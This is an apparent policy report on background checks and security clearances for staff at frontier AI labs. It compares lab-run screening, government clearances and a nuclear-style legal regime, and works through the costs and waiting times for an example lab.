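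Their example of a researcher, Dr. Chen, shows how everyday habits affect the number of people who need deep vetting. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. At a lab with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel, and the dozens of employees who can read it now know the secret. At a stricter lab, someone on the other team writes a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. Chen can then do her work without needing deep vetting.

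The main difficulty is deciding whom to vet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each lab, and a breakthrough may come from a team that nobody thought to list. Some insights are valuable for only a few weeks, and a thorough investigation may take longer than that. Strict boundaries also hamper researchers who need to combine ideas from several areas. At the top level, the restrictions include a ban on remote work, limits on travel and possibly a requirement to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be protective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

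A lab can combine the three rules, much as the government does. The federal list of critical-sensitive jobs includes some defined by access, such as control over proprietary information, and others defined by subject, such as developing war plans. For a lab, the most sensible combination is light checks for everyone and deep vetting for the custodians of model weights and the people on a few especially valuable research projects.

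### The example lab's levels

The standard leaves detailed definitions of the SenL levels to a separate document, so applying the framework to the example lab takes some judgment. The 200 weight custodians clearly belong at SenL-5. The 2,000 researchers and engineers fit best at SenL-4, the lowest level that includes interviews. Of the other 2,800 staff, suppose that 500 regularly hear about unreleased work, including some executives, their assistants and product engineers. They go to SenL-3. Another 800 have some access to internal technical systems and go to SenL-2, and the remaining 1,500 go to SenL-1.

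If deep vetting means the interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5, 2,200 people need it at the start. The table shows how that number changes under three alternatives.

| Level | Starting point | Custodians cut to 30 | Interviews for 30 custodians only | 30 custodians plus five secret projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-5 | 200 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| SenL-4 | 2,000 | 2,170 | 0 | 300 |
| SenL-3 | 500 | 500 | 2,670 | 2,370 |
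| SenL-2 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| SenL-1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| **Needing deep vetting** | **2,200** | **2,200** | **30** | **330** |

RAND advises letting fewer people reach the weights. Following that advice by cutting the custodians from 200 to 30 shrinks SenL-5 by 85 percent. But if the other 170 keep their deep access to unreleased models, they move to SenL-4 and still need interviews, so the total stays at 2,200.

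The total falls sharply if the lab interviews only people with direct access to the weights. The other researchers would use unreleased models through software that blocks direct access to the weights, and the lab would have to accept SenL-3 as sufficient for them. Only the 30 custodians would then need deep vetting, compared with 200 if the lab had kept all its original custodians. This protects the weights at low cost, but 2,170 people who know many of the algorithmic secrets would never be interviewed.

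Adding subject-based coverage closes part of that gap. If the lab picks five projects and lists 60 people for each, following Aschenbrenner's guess of dozens of people per breakthrough, another 300 people need interviews. The total rises to 330, or 15 percent of the original number. This assumes that project staff don't share their secrets outside the project. Posting a single recipe to a channel with 400 readers would more than double the total.

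The lab must also find every copy of the weights. Researchers have sometimes kept copies on laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI. Anyone with a copy is a custodian in practice, even if the official list has only 30 names.

The Red Zone rule could cancel much of the saving. If all the researchers worked on covered models, the original 200 custodians would each have to escort 10 people on average, while 30 custodians would each have to escort about 72. The lab would have to restore most of the SenL-5 clearances it had removed, unless it could keep most research outside the Red Zones or the task force limited the rule to the Weight Enclaves.

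## Who may do the vetting, and under what law

Whoever vets a lab's staff needs the legal authority to do it. The lab can check its own staff as an ordinary employer, and the government can clear those who work on classified contracts. Congress can also require vetting at private companies, as it has for nuclear power plants. The choice among these determines which records an investigator can see, who makes the final decision and how a rejected person can challenge it.

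### Vetting by the lab itself

A private employer doesn't need special permission to verify identities, call former employers, search court records or read an applicant's publications. But it can't search the FBI's fingerprint records unless a law specifically allows it, and it has no access to intelligence files. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests.

Most employers hire a screening company, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies. This federal law covers criminal records, job history and interviews as well as credit. The lab has to tell the candidate in a separate document that it may order a report, and it needs their written permission. If the screening company will interview acquaintances about the candidate's character, the lab must disclose that too.

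If the lab plans to reject someone because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can dispute errors with the screening company, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The lab only has to wait a reasonable time before finalizing its decision, and nobody outside the lab has to review that decision.

California, where several leading labs are headquartered, adds stricter rules through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). The lab must name the screening company in advance and let the candidate request a copy of the report by ticking a box. Anyone who ticks it must get the copy within three business days of the lab receiving the report, even if the lab hires them. A lab that searches public records itself must normally give the candidate what it finds within seven days, unless the candidate has waived that right.

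Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, believes these rules effectively stop companies from checking staff for foreign influence. He co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), he argued that an employer should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. He asked Congress to override the California law and give technology companies federal authority to do such checks.

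His concern is reasonable, because a spy who passed the check could read the report and learn which front companies or recruitment programs the investigator had looked for. But he overstates the legal barrier. The act does not prohibit foreign-influence checks, and Lyons gave no example of a company that dropped one because of it. An employer that orders a report because it suspects misconduct doesn't have to give the usual notice or get consent. The lab's own analysts may also be able to keep their conclusions private, since the rule for in-house checks covers only public records.

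The financial risk is also modest for a large lab. Someone who sues individually over a violation can recover at least $10,000. The example lab might choose deep vetting for 330 people (30 weight custodians and 300 members of secret projects). If it used a faulty consent form for all of them and each one sued, the minimum damages would be $3.3 million, which is less than 2 percent of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra.

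A bigger problem for labs is that the relevant information may not be in any record they can search. Lyons pointed out that members of foreign talent programs, which governments use to recruit scientists and engineers, have no legal duty to disclose their membership. An employer may therefore have no way of knowing that a new engineer draws a second salary from such a program. Overriding California's law would not change that. Lyons also proposed a public registry of organizations supported by countries of concern, but an individual applicant might never appear in it.

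### Clearances through classified contracts

Companies that handle classified government information fall under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created in 1993. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that performs most background investigations, runs the program for the Defense Department and dozens of other agencies.

A company first needs a facility clearance, a decision that the company as a whole may access classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a contract that requires this access. The company then discloses its foreign ownership and other ties, signs a security agreement and appoints officials to run its security and insider-threat programs. Those officials and the company's top manager need their own clearances. If foreign investors have too much influence, the government can require changes to how the company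 is run.

The company can then request clearances for other employees, but only as many as its classified work requires. The program's rules forbid it to request extra clearances to build up a reserve of cleared staff. The government investigates each person and decides whether they are eligible. The company learns the decision but normally doesn't see the investigation file.

A lab can't bring its commercial research into this system just by calling it sensitive. Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A training method that a lab develops with its own money normally meets none of those conditions. An agency could pay for a project, classify the results and sponsor clearances for the people working on it, but the lab would then lose much of its freedom to publish or sell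 what it learned.

Some labs now have more classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over military uses of Claude models. A lab that relies on clearances therefore depends on its relationship with the government as well as on the trustworthiness of its staff.

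The example lab would get only partial coverage this way. If 60 of its 330 most sensitive employees worked on a classified contract, the government could clear those 60, but the other 270 would need another kind of vetting. If 40 percent of the 330 are non-citizens, as in the lab's sensitive posts overall, about 132 could not normally get a clearance under any contract.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, recommends considering clearances for some lab staff so that the government can share warnings with them, which is the reason Sella Nevo gave. But cleared employees would need specially secured rooms to receive the information, and they couldn't pass it on freely to colleagues.

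Contractor employees who are refused a clearance have fairly strong appeal rights, thanks to an engineer, William Greene. He lost his clearance in 1953, and then his job at a defense contractor, partly because of statements from people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower set new rules the following year.

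Under the current version, the government gives the employee written reasons for refusing or revoking a clearance. The employee can reply, bring a lawyer to a hearing before an administrative judge, and, in most circumstances, question witnesses against them. If they lose, they can go to an appeal board. But the judge must resolve doubts in favor of national security. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, ordinary courts have also generally refused to reconsider whether someone deserves a clearance.

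### The nuclear industry's model

Federal law requires vetting at nuclear power plants, even though they are private workplaces where most employees handle little or no classified information. Nevo cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent for screening AI staff. The main rule, section 73.56, covers people who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort and people who could damage the plant's safety or security electronically, even if they never go inside.

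The plant operator has to vet each of them in roughly this order:

1. The operator explains what it will check and gets the applicant's written consent. Applicants can withdraw it later, but then they can't get access.
2. It verifies the applicant's identity and checks their job, education and credit history. It also asks about their reputation, including by contacting people they didn't list as references.
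3. It sends their fingerprints to the commission, which obtains any criminal record from the FBI and passes it back to the operator.
4. The applicant takes a written psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews them if the results raise concerns, or if they will hold certain critical jobs.
5. A reviewing official who works for the operator weighs the results and decides whether the applicant is trustworthy and reliable.
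6. After that, colleagues watch for worrying behavior, supervisors review the employee every year, and the employee has to report arrests. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

Before refusing someone over an FBI record, the operator must show them the record and give them at least ten days to challenge it. It must also give everyone it rejects its reasons, a chance to add information, and an impartial review by its own management. The rule doesn't require an outside judge. Rejected people can't have access during the review.

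This arrangement would suit an AI lab in some ways. The government supplies a record that a private employer couldn't otherwise get, and the company still makes the decision. The rule does not require US citizenship, so a similar one could cover all 330 people in the example lab's deep vetting, including the 132 non-citizens.

Nuclear vetting, though, is mainly meant to stop a different threat, sabotage, so it looks for signs such as criminal behavior and psychological problems. A disciplined spy, or an engineer who secretly runs a company in China as Ding did, may show none of them. The checks can also miss the people they are meant to find. Sharif Mobley worked as a laborer at several US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 on suspicion of belonging to al-Qaeda. This one case doesn't show how often the checks fail, or whether Mobley was dangerous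 when he worked at the plants.

An AI version would therefore need to look for hidden foreign ties, probably by searching intelligence records. Agencies are unlikely to give secret files to a private company, so they would probably tell the lab only whether they had a concern. The lab would then be deciding on evidence that neither it nor the employee could examine, which would undermine one of the model's main attractions.

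| | Lab's own checks | Clearance | Nuclear-style law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Public, job and credit records; interviews | The same, plus government criminal and intelligence records | Similar to the lab's own checks, plus FBI criminal records and a psychological test |
| **Who decides** | The lab | The government | The company, under federal rules |
| **What the lab sees** | The full report | Normally only the result | The full results |
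| **Appeal** | Dispute over errors; no outside review | Hearing before a judge, then an appeal board | Impartial review within the company |

Only Congress could create such a system for AI labs, and if the law had an expiration date, Congress would have to keep renewing it. A federal program for high-risk chemical plants included checking workers against the government's terrorist watch list. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023.

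Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. They concluded that mandatory government standards would give AI labs the most security but place the heaviest burden on the industry. They rated voluntary cooperation low on security, and their recommendation to open existing government screening programs to lab employees falls in that category.

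### Government offers of help in 2026

The Trump administration has so far chosen the voluntary approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and testing the companies' defenses.

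The memorandum requires agencies to form partnerships but not to offer vetting, and companies can refuse it. An agency could just advise a lab on designing a screening program, or it could search its own records for an employee's name. A records search would be far more useful to the lab, because no private investigator can do it. But the White House does not specify which records agencies would search, what they would tell the lab or how a rejected employee could appeal. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It also leaves the FCRA and ICRAA in place, so a lab that accepted government help would still have to follow both laws in its own checks.

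The deadline for the partnerships passed on October 3. It is not publicly known whether any agency has vetted a lab's employees under them. Some of the arrangements may be secret, since the memorandum called for a classified annex. In July the White House had still not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, testified to the House Intelligence Committee after the memorandum came out. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* (Feith), he still listed vetting and investigative support among the things Washington should establish for the labs.

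Congress has also preferred guidance and reporting to direct vetting. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI that cover workforce risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The standards concern the AI that the Pentagon uses, so they would not automatically apply to a lab's commercial research.

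Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would go further. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. As Vincent describes it, they would have to report who has access to their model weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. The government would learn who had access to the weights, but the lab would still decide whether to trust those people.

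A related House amendment shows how reluctant lawmakers have been to impose vetting. The text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for guidance on personnel vetting, monitoring and protection against espionage, but explicitly does not require AI contractors to adopt it.

Two other bills would expand the role of the NSA's AI Security Center, which is also meant to help deliver the partnerships. One would have the center write a security playbook covering insider threats and the theft of model weights, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. The other, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the center additional functions. A playbook could help labs design better checks, but it would not give them access to government records.

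### The NSA's plan for cryptography research

The NSA may require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Geo News. The agency also wants to see significant code-breaking results first and to limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The article relies on two anonymous sources, who said the NSA had already shared its proposed rules with AI companies.

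Nobody has publicly explained whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. The program for classified contracts would not be enough, because the labs do much of this research with their own money. The government could make clearances a condition of its contracts, or try to use export controls. It could also ask Congress for a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when a private person produces it.

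In the meantime, the government has relied on requests. The two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

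VandeHei compares the NSA's wider, unpublicized scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he considers the cooperation on encryption sensible. Informal requests can work quickly, but they leave researchers without a formal decision to appeal. If a private conversation between the NSA and a chief executive stops a researcher's project, the researcher has fewer ways to challenge the outcome than a contractor who loses a clearance.

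### Objections to government control

Critics of the cryptography plan doubt that it would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert quoted by Reuters, argues that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. A clearance rule might still slow those companies if they depended on stealing American results, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal them. But the rule would also slow the Americans. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates concern AI models generally, so the gap in cryptography could be larger or smaller.

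A broader worry is that clearances would let the government decide who may do private research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in this case, arguing that the state has an unusually strong interest in encryption and is right to decide "who sees what when". But he called encryption a special case, so his argument doesn't justify clearances for AI research in general. Feith also wants to limit the government's reach into private companies. He told Congress not to turn every promising startup into a classified contractor, and said stricter duties should come with access to secrets or sensitive contracts.

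Requiring clearances would also give officials a way to punish people for their politics. In April 2025 the president revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne about a week later. If researchers at a frontier lab needed clearances for most of their work, a similar order could stop much of its research.

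Courts can sometimes intervene when clearances are suspended in retaliation. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an executive order that targeted the law firm Perkins Coie and suspended its employees' clearances. The judge ruled that the order was unconstitutional retaliation, and the government appealed. Such lawsuits are easier when a president announces his motive publicly. If an official quietly found a plausible security concern instead, the decision would be much harder to challenge, because judges rarely question the merits of clearance decisions.

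The government can also put pressure on a whole company by ending its contracts. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block the use of an AI system the military depends on. If a lab lost its classified contracts over a dispute like Anthropic's, its staff would lose the basis for their access to classified information, however trustworthy they were.

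A nuclear-style law would reduce the danger of government misuse because the company, not the government, makes the decision. The nuclear rules also forbid operators to use FBI records in ways that violate free-speech rights. But a company can misuse vetting too, for example by rejecting an employee who has criticized its safety practices. California bars employers from trying to control their employees' political activities, but an employee might struggle to prove why the company rejected them. An independent appeal would help, but neither the nuclear rules nor the ordinary law on background checks requires one.

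For scientists, the most serious concern is that restrictions could reach research that has never been classified. The NSA has rarely used clearances to control theoretical work. One of the anonymous sources in the Reuters article warned that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. A narrower alternative dates from 1981, when a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. A similar review of AI results would give the agency early warning without requiring every researcher to get a clearance, but it would not stop an insider from leaking the results first.

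## Background investigations and the decision to grant access

Suppose the example lab wins a classified contract and sponsors Mei, one of its engineers, for a Top Secret clearance. She is 32, grew up in China and became a US citizen in 2023. Her parents live in Shanghai, where she owns half of an apartment. She used marijuana, which California allows, until five months ago. Last year she earned $30,000 advising a startup in Singapore and never told the lab. Mei has never spied for anyone, but the government doesn't know that when she applies.

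### The SF-86 form

Mei starts by filling out the SF-86. She lists her homes and jobs from the past ten years, her close relatives, and three people who know her well. She also reports foreign contacts, foreign travel, drug use and serious money problems over the past seven years. She then signs releases that let investigators collect records about her.

A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. The government also encourages applicants to be honest about drugs by promising not to use their truthful answers as evidence in a criminal case. A lab could similarly promise not to fire existing staff for what they admit on its own form.

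Mei reports her parents, the apartment and the marijuana. She leaves out the advisory work because she thinks of it as a favor to a friend.

### Records, interviews and references

Investigators first check Mei's fingerprints against FBI files, search court and credit records, and confirm her degrees and jobs. Because she has foreign ties, she gets the extra screening that DCSA runs automatically on defense applicants with such ties. The screening costs $74, and any inquiries abroad add $990 (DCSA, 2025).

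For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mainly on records and interview the applicant only if something raises a question. For Top Secret, they always interview the applicant, and they also talk to supervisors, colleagues, neighbors and references, including people the applicant didn't name. These interviews are the main reason a Top Secret investigation costs about 13 times as much as a Secret one.

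The investigator goes through the form with Mei and asks whether she left anything out. Mei mentions the startup, explains who paid her and offers her bank statements. If she had said nothing, the investigators might never have found out, because consulting income doesn't appear on a credit report. But a former colleague could have told them, and they would then have treated the omission as a possible lie.

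When they finish, the investigators send their findings to an adjudicator for the decision.

### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators across the government use the same criteria, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued. ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) contains the directive's text.

| Guideline | Main concern |
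|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, spying, terrorism or violence against the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or assets abroad that create pressure or divided loyalty |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests over those of the United States |
| D. Sexual behavior | Crimes, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
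| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially lying during vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use or misuse of prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, even without a conviction |
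| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate mishandling of secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Other work that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access to computer systems or misuse of them |

Each guideline lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could ease the concern, known as mitigating conditions. An unpaid debt counts for less, for example, if it came from a medical emergency and the person is paying it off. Seeking counseling can't by itself count against an applicant.

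The adjudicator then judges what ODNI calls the "whole person", weighing nine factors that include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether it could expose them to pressure and how likely they are to do it again. A single serious problem or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator must refuse access if doubt remains.

This flexibility lets an adjudicator forgive a mistake that a fixed rule would penalize, but it also means two careful adjudicators can reach different decisions on the same file.

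### Judging a borderline applicant

Mei's parents raise a concern under Guideline B because someone in China could threaten them or offer them favors. ODNI tells adjudicators to consider whether the country is known to target Americans for sensitive information, so parents in Shanghai raise more concern than parents in Toronto would. Mei's close ties to the United States count in her favor. The apartment is a smaller problem if it is worth little compared with her US savings and lab stock, because a threat to seize it would then give a foreign government less power over her.

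An employee's stock in the lab could raise a concern under Guideline F, which treats sudden wealth as a possible sign of spying. The lab's pay records would quickly resolve it, because wealth from a legal source is a mitigating condition.

Her marijuana use is harder to excuse. Guideline H follows federal drug law, so its legality in California doesn't help her. She can offer to sign a statement that she won't use drugs again and accepts losing her clearance if she does, but five months is a short time to show that she has stopped.

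Her work for the startup raises concerns under Guideline L, which covers paid work for foreign organizations, and Guideline B, which covers foreign business ties. Guideline E also applies, both because she left the work off the form and because of any promise to her employer that she broke. Correcting an omission before anyone confronts the applicant is a mitigating condition, so bringing it up in the interview helps her a great deal. If an investigator had produced the payment records first, she would probably have lost the case on the omission alone.

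Even so, a cautious adjudicator would probably refuse Mei now. Her marijuana use is recent, and she hid foreign income from her employer. After a year without drugs or undisclosed work, she would have a much better case, although her parents living in Shanghai would still be a concern.

The government can sometimes grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring. But according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, DCSA offers this under only five guidelines. They include drugs and finances but not foreign influence or personal conduct, so conditions could help with only part of Mei's case.

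Many AI researchers would face similar questions because they have family abroad, live where marijuana is legal and can easily find paid advisory work. A lab that copied all 13 guidelines would reject some people for habits that have little to do with stealing secrets. Labs have a stronger reason to copy the rules on honesty, foreign ties and outside work. For example, Ding's case involved an undisclosed company, and Alfozan's involved a foreign job offer.

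### How often the government refuses people

Nobody publishes an overall refusal rate, and the agency figures that exist vary widely. In fiscal year 2015 the CIA refused 8.5 percent of first-time applicants, while the State Department approved 99.9 percent, according to Government Executive's *Federal Agencies Continue to Shed Security Clearance Holders* (2016). In fiscal year 2014 the National Security Agency had the highest refusal rate, 9.2 percent, and the FBI the lowest, 0.1 percent, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

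The agencies count refusals differently. Jones explains that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant during an earlier suitability review without recording a clearance denial. The most recent large count comes from DCSA, which closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and denied or revoked eligibility in 1,810 of them, or 0.22 percent. That total also covers other kinds of decisions and people who already had clearances, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how often applicants are refused.

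The example lab would lose about five of its 2,200 staff in sensitive roles at DCSA's rate, and 187 at the CIA's. Neither figure includes people who withdraw or never apply because they expect a refusal.

Financial problems were the most common reason for refusal in the only published breakdown, which covers 486 contractor employees denied clearances in 2017. According to Jones, they were a factor in 378 cases, personal conduct in 102, drugs in 66 and foreign influence in 33, with some cases involving more than one reason. The pattern at an AI lab would probably differ, since its researchers earn high salaries and more of them have relatives abroad.

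### Waiting times, prices and backlog

Among clearance applicants, contractors' employees are the closest match for lab staff. They wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to 2026 figures from ClearanceJobs. For Top Secret, starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore speed up only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

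Applicants to intelligence agencies often wait longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* gives an average wait of nine to 12 months, including a polygraph test at some agencies.

Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages for April to June 2026 of 82 days for high-risk jobs, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and 57 days for moderate-risk jobs, which include those needing Secret clearance. These averages cover every case, whereas earlier reports left out the slowest tenth. With the slowest tenth left out, the high-risk average fell from 157 days to 67 in nine months.

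Older official figures on waiting times deserve some skepticism. GAO found errors in 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it checked, and concluded that much of the data the government gave Congress for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

The backlog has also shrunk, though it has started to grow again. It fell from 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026), congressional testimony by DCSA's then acting director. By the summer it had risen to more than 152,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although the council's main report gives 121,000 for the same quarter. The council blames new demand and a surge of alerts about people who already have clearances.

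Since October 2026, DCSA has charged agencies $455 for a Secret investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one. Defense agencies pay $735 and $6,240, including adjudication. The government covers the cost of clearing contractors' staff.

### What automation has changed

Software can now approve simple cases without a manual review. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 39 of the 68 agencies the government wants to use this service had adopted it by mid-2026, and it gets people to work weeks sooner. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a DCSA official said AI had cut parts of background checks from months to hours. The official described AI making "little tiny decisions" and passing the results to a person.

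DCSA's 2026 strategic plan promises that "people will own every trust decision". That is hard to reconcile with automatic approvals, unless the agency means only that people set the rules and handle the difficult cases. An applicant like Mei would still need a person to weigh her foreign ties, so automation would help her mainly by freeing adjudicators from easier files.

The larger overhaul is late. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA had failed at its core purpose under its previous leaders and that the new computer system for vetting would not be fully in place until fiscal year 2028.

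### What people do while they wait

About 80 percent of federal workers start before their investigation is finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data. These workers start after a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. From April to June 2026, this step took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 days for moderate-risk ones.

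Contractors use a similar shortcut, the interim clearance. DCSA has historically granted interim Secret access in about a week, according to *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*. Without interim access, a new employee can do only unclassified work. In September 2026, about 250 of the federal cybersecurity agency's prospective hires were still waiting for clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

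Interim clearances give early access to some people whom the full investigation later rejects. Jones's breakdown covers 486 contractor employees whom the government eventually refused. Of these, 165 had received interim clearances, and 151 of them had an existing problem that they did not disclose and that the quick checks missed. The quick checks therefore depend heavily on applicants telling the truth. Because the breakdown includes only people who were refused, it doesn't show how often interim clearances go wrong overall.

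A lab could limit new researchers to published models, or to unreleased models used through software that blocks copying, until their vetting is complete. Such limits would work better for weight custodians than for researchers, who start to learn valuable methods as soon as they join a project.

### The example lab's cost and queue

The table applies the government's prices and contractor waiting times to three plans for the example lab. The last column assumes that each employee costs the lab $400,000 a year and can do half their normal work while waiting. It also treats everyone as eligible, although the government could not normally clear the 880 non-citizens.

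| Plan | Government fees | Total waiting time | Cost of lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret for all 2,200 | $13.7 million | 1,465 person-years | $293 million |
| Top Secret for 200 custodians, Secret for the other 2,000 | $2.7 million | 1,213 person-years | $243 million |
| Top Secret for 30 custodians and 300 people on secret projects | $2.1 million | 220 person-years | $44 million |

In all three plans, the delay costs far more than the investigations. Inquiries abroad for all 880 non-citizens would add only $0.9 million to the first plan. Replacing most of the Top Secret investigations with Secret ones would save $11 million in fees but shorten the wait by only 46 days per person.

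The lab could avoid most of the lost work by letting current staff keep working while investigators check them, though this would mean accepting a risk it already runs for another eight months. New hires are a lasting problem. If a fifth of the sensitive staff left each year, the lab would need 440 replacements a year, and about 293 people, or 13 percent of all sensitive posts, would be waiting for clearance at any time.

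DCSA completed 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to Overbaugh, so 2,200 more cases would add 1.5 percent. A private team that finished 25 thorough cases a week would need 88 weeks to investigate all 2,200 people, but only about 13 weeks for the 330 in the third plan. Under any plan, the lab should start with the custodians, since they could do the most damage in a single theft.

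### The USIS case

Pressure to clear a queue can lower the quality of investigations. USIS was the largest private contractor doing background investigations for OPM. In 2014 the Justice Department accused the company of sending OPM at least 665,000 cases between 2008 and 2012 without completing the quality review its contract required. Those were about 40 percent of its cases in that period. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing".

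USIS allegedly skipped its final check of the reports from 665,000 investigations. Some of the investigations may therefore have been thorough, although people often describe them all as incomplete. According to the complaint, USIS used software to release files in bulk when it needed to meet its revenue targets, since OPM paid it for finished cases. Blake Percival, a manager at USIS, exposed the practice in a 2011 whistleblower suit.

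USIS settled in 2015 without admitting liability and gave up its claim to at least $30 million from OPM. It had also carried out a background investigation of Edward Snowden in 2011, though missing a warning sign is a different failure from missing a review.

A lab that hired a screening company would face the same risk, because its managers would want new researchers to start quickly and would rarely look at the files. To reduce that risk, the lab could have a second firm repeat a random sample of the interviews. It could also avoid paying purely per finished case, since that arrangement gave USIS a reason to rush.

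### The theft of OPM's files

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials suspected China, whose government denied responsibility.

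Some of the stolen files contained completed SF-86 forms. A foreign intelligence service could use them to find people with debts, affairs, drug problems or relatives within its reach. It could also look for undercover officers by checking which staff at an American embassy were missing from the files. The people in the files can't change their fingerprints or family history as they would a stolen password.

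A lab's vetting files would be smaller than a government's but in some ways more useful to a spy, because they would identify the people who can access the model weights and describe what might persuade or frighten each of them. Igor D'iu's handlers allegedly had to compile similar profiles of a defense company's staff themselves.

The lab could limit the damage by keeping the files off its ordinary network and deleting interview notes once the deadline for disputes has passed. For most purposes, managers need only the decision and its date. But deleting the notes would make it harder to notice later if someone's story changed, so the lab might keep fuller records only on the custodians.

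### Whether screening at entry predicts betrayal

There is little public evidence that background investigations can predict who will become a spy. ODNI writes that lying during vetting "may be predictive" of a person's willingness or ability to protect secrets, but cites no study. The idea is plausible, since someone who hides a foreign job from an investigator might hide other things, but that doesn't establish how much more often such people steal secrets.

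It is hard to study whether background investigations identify the people who would misuse access. People who fail the investigation never get access, so nobody learns what they would have done with it. Known spies are also so rare that even a large study would contain only a few. The Government Accountability Office placed the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of how good its investigations were.

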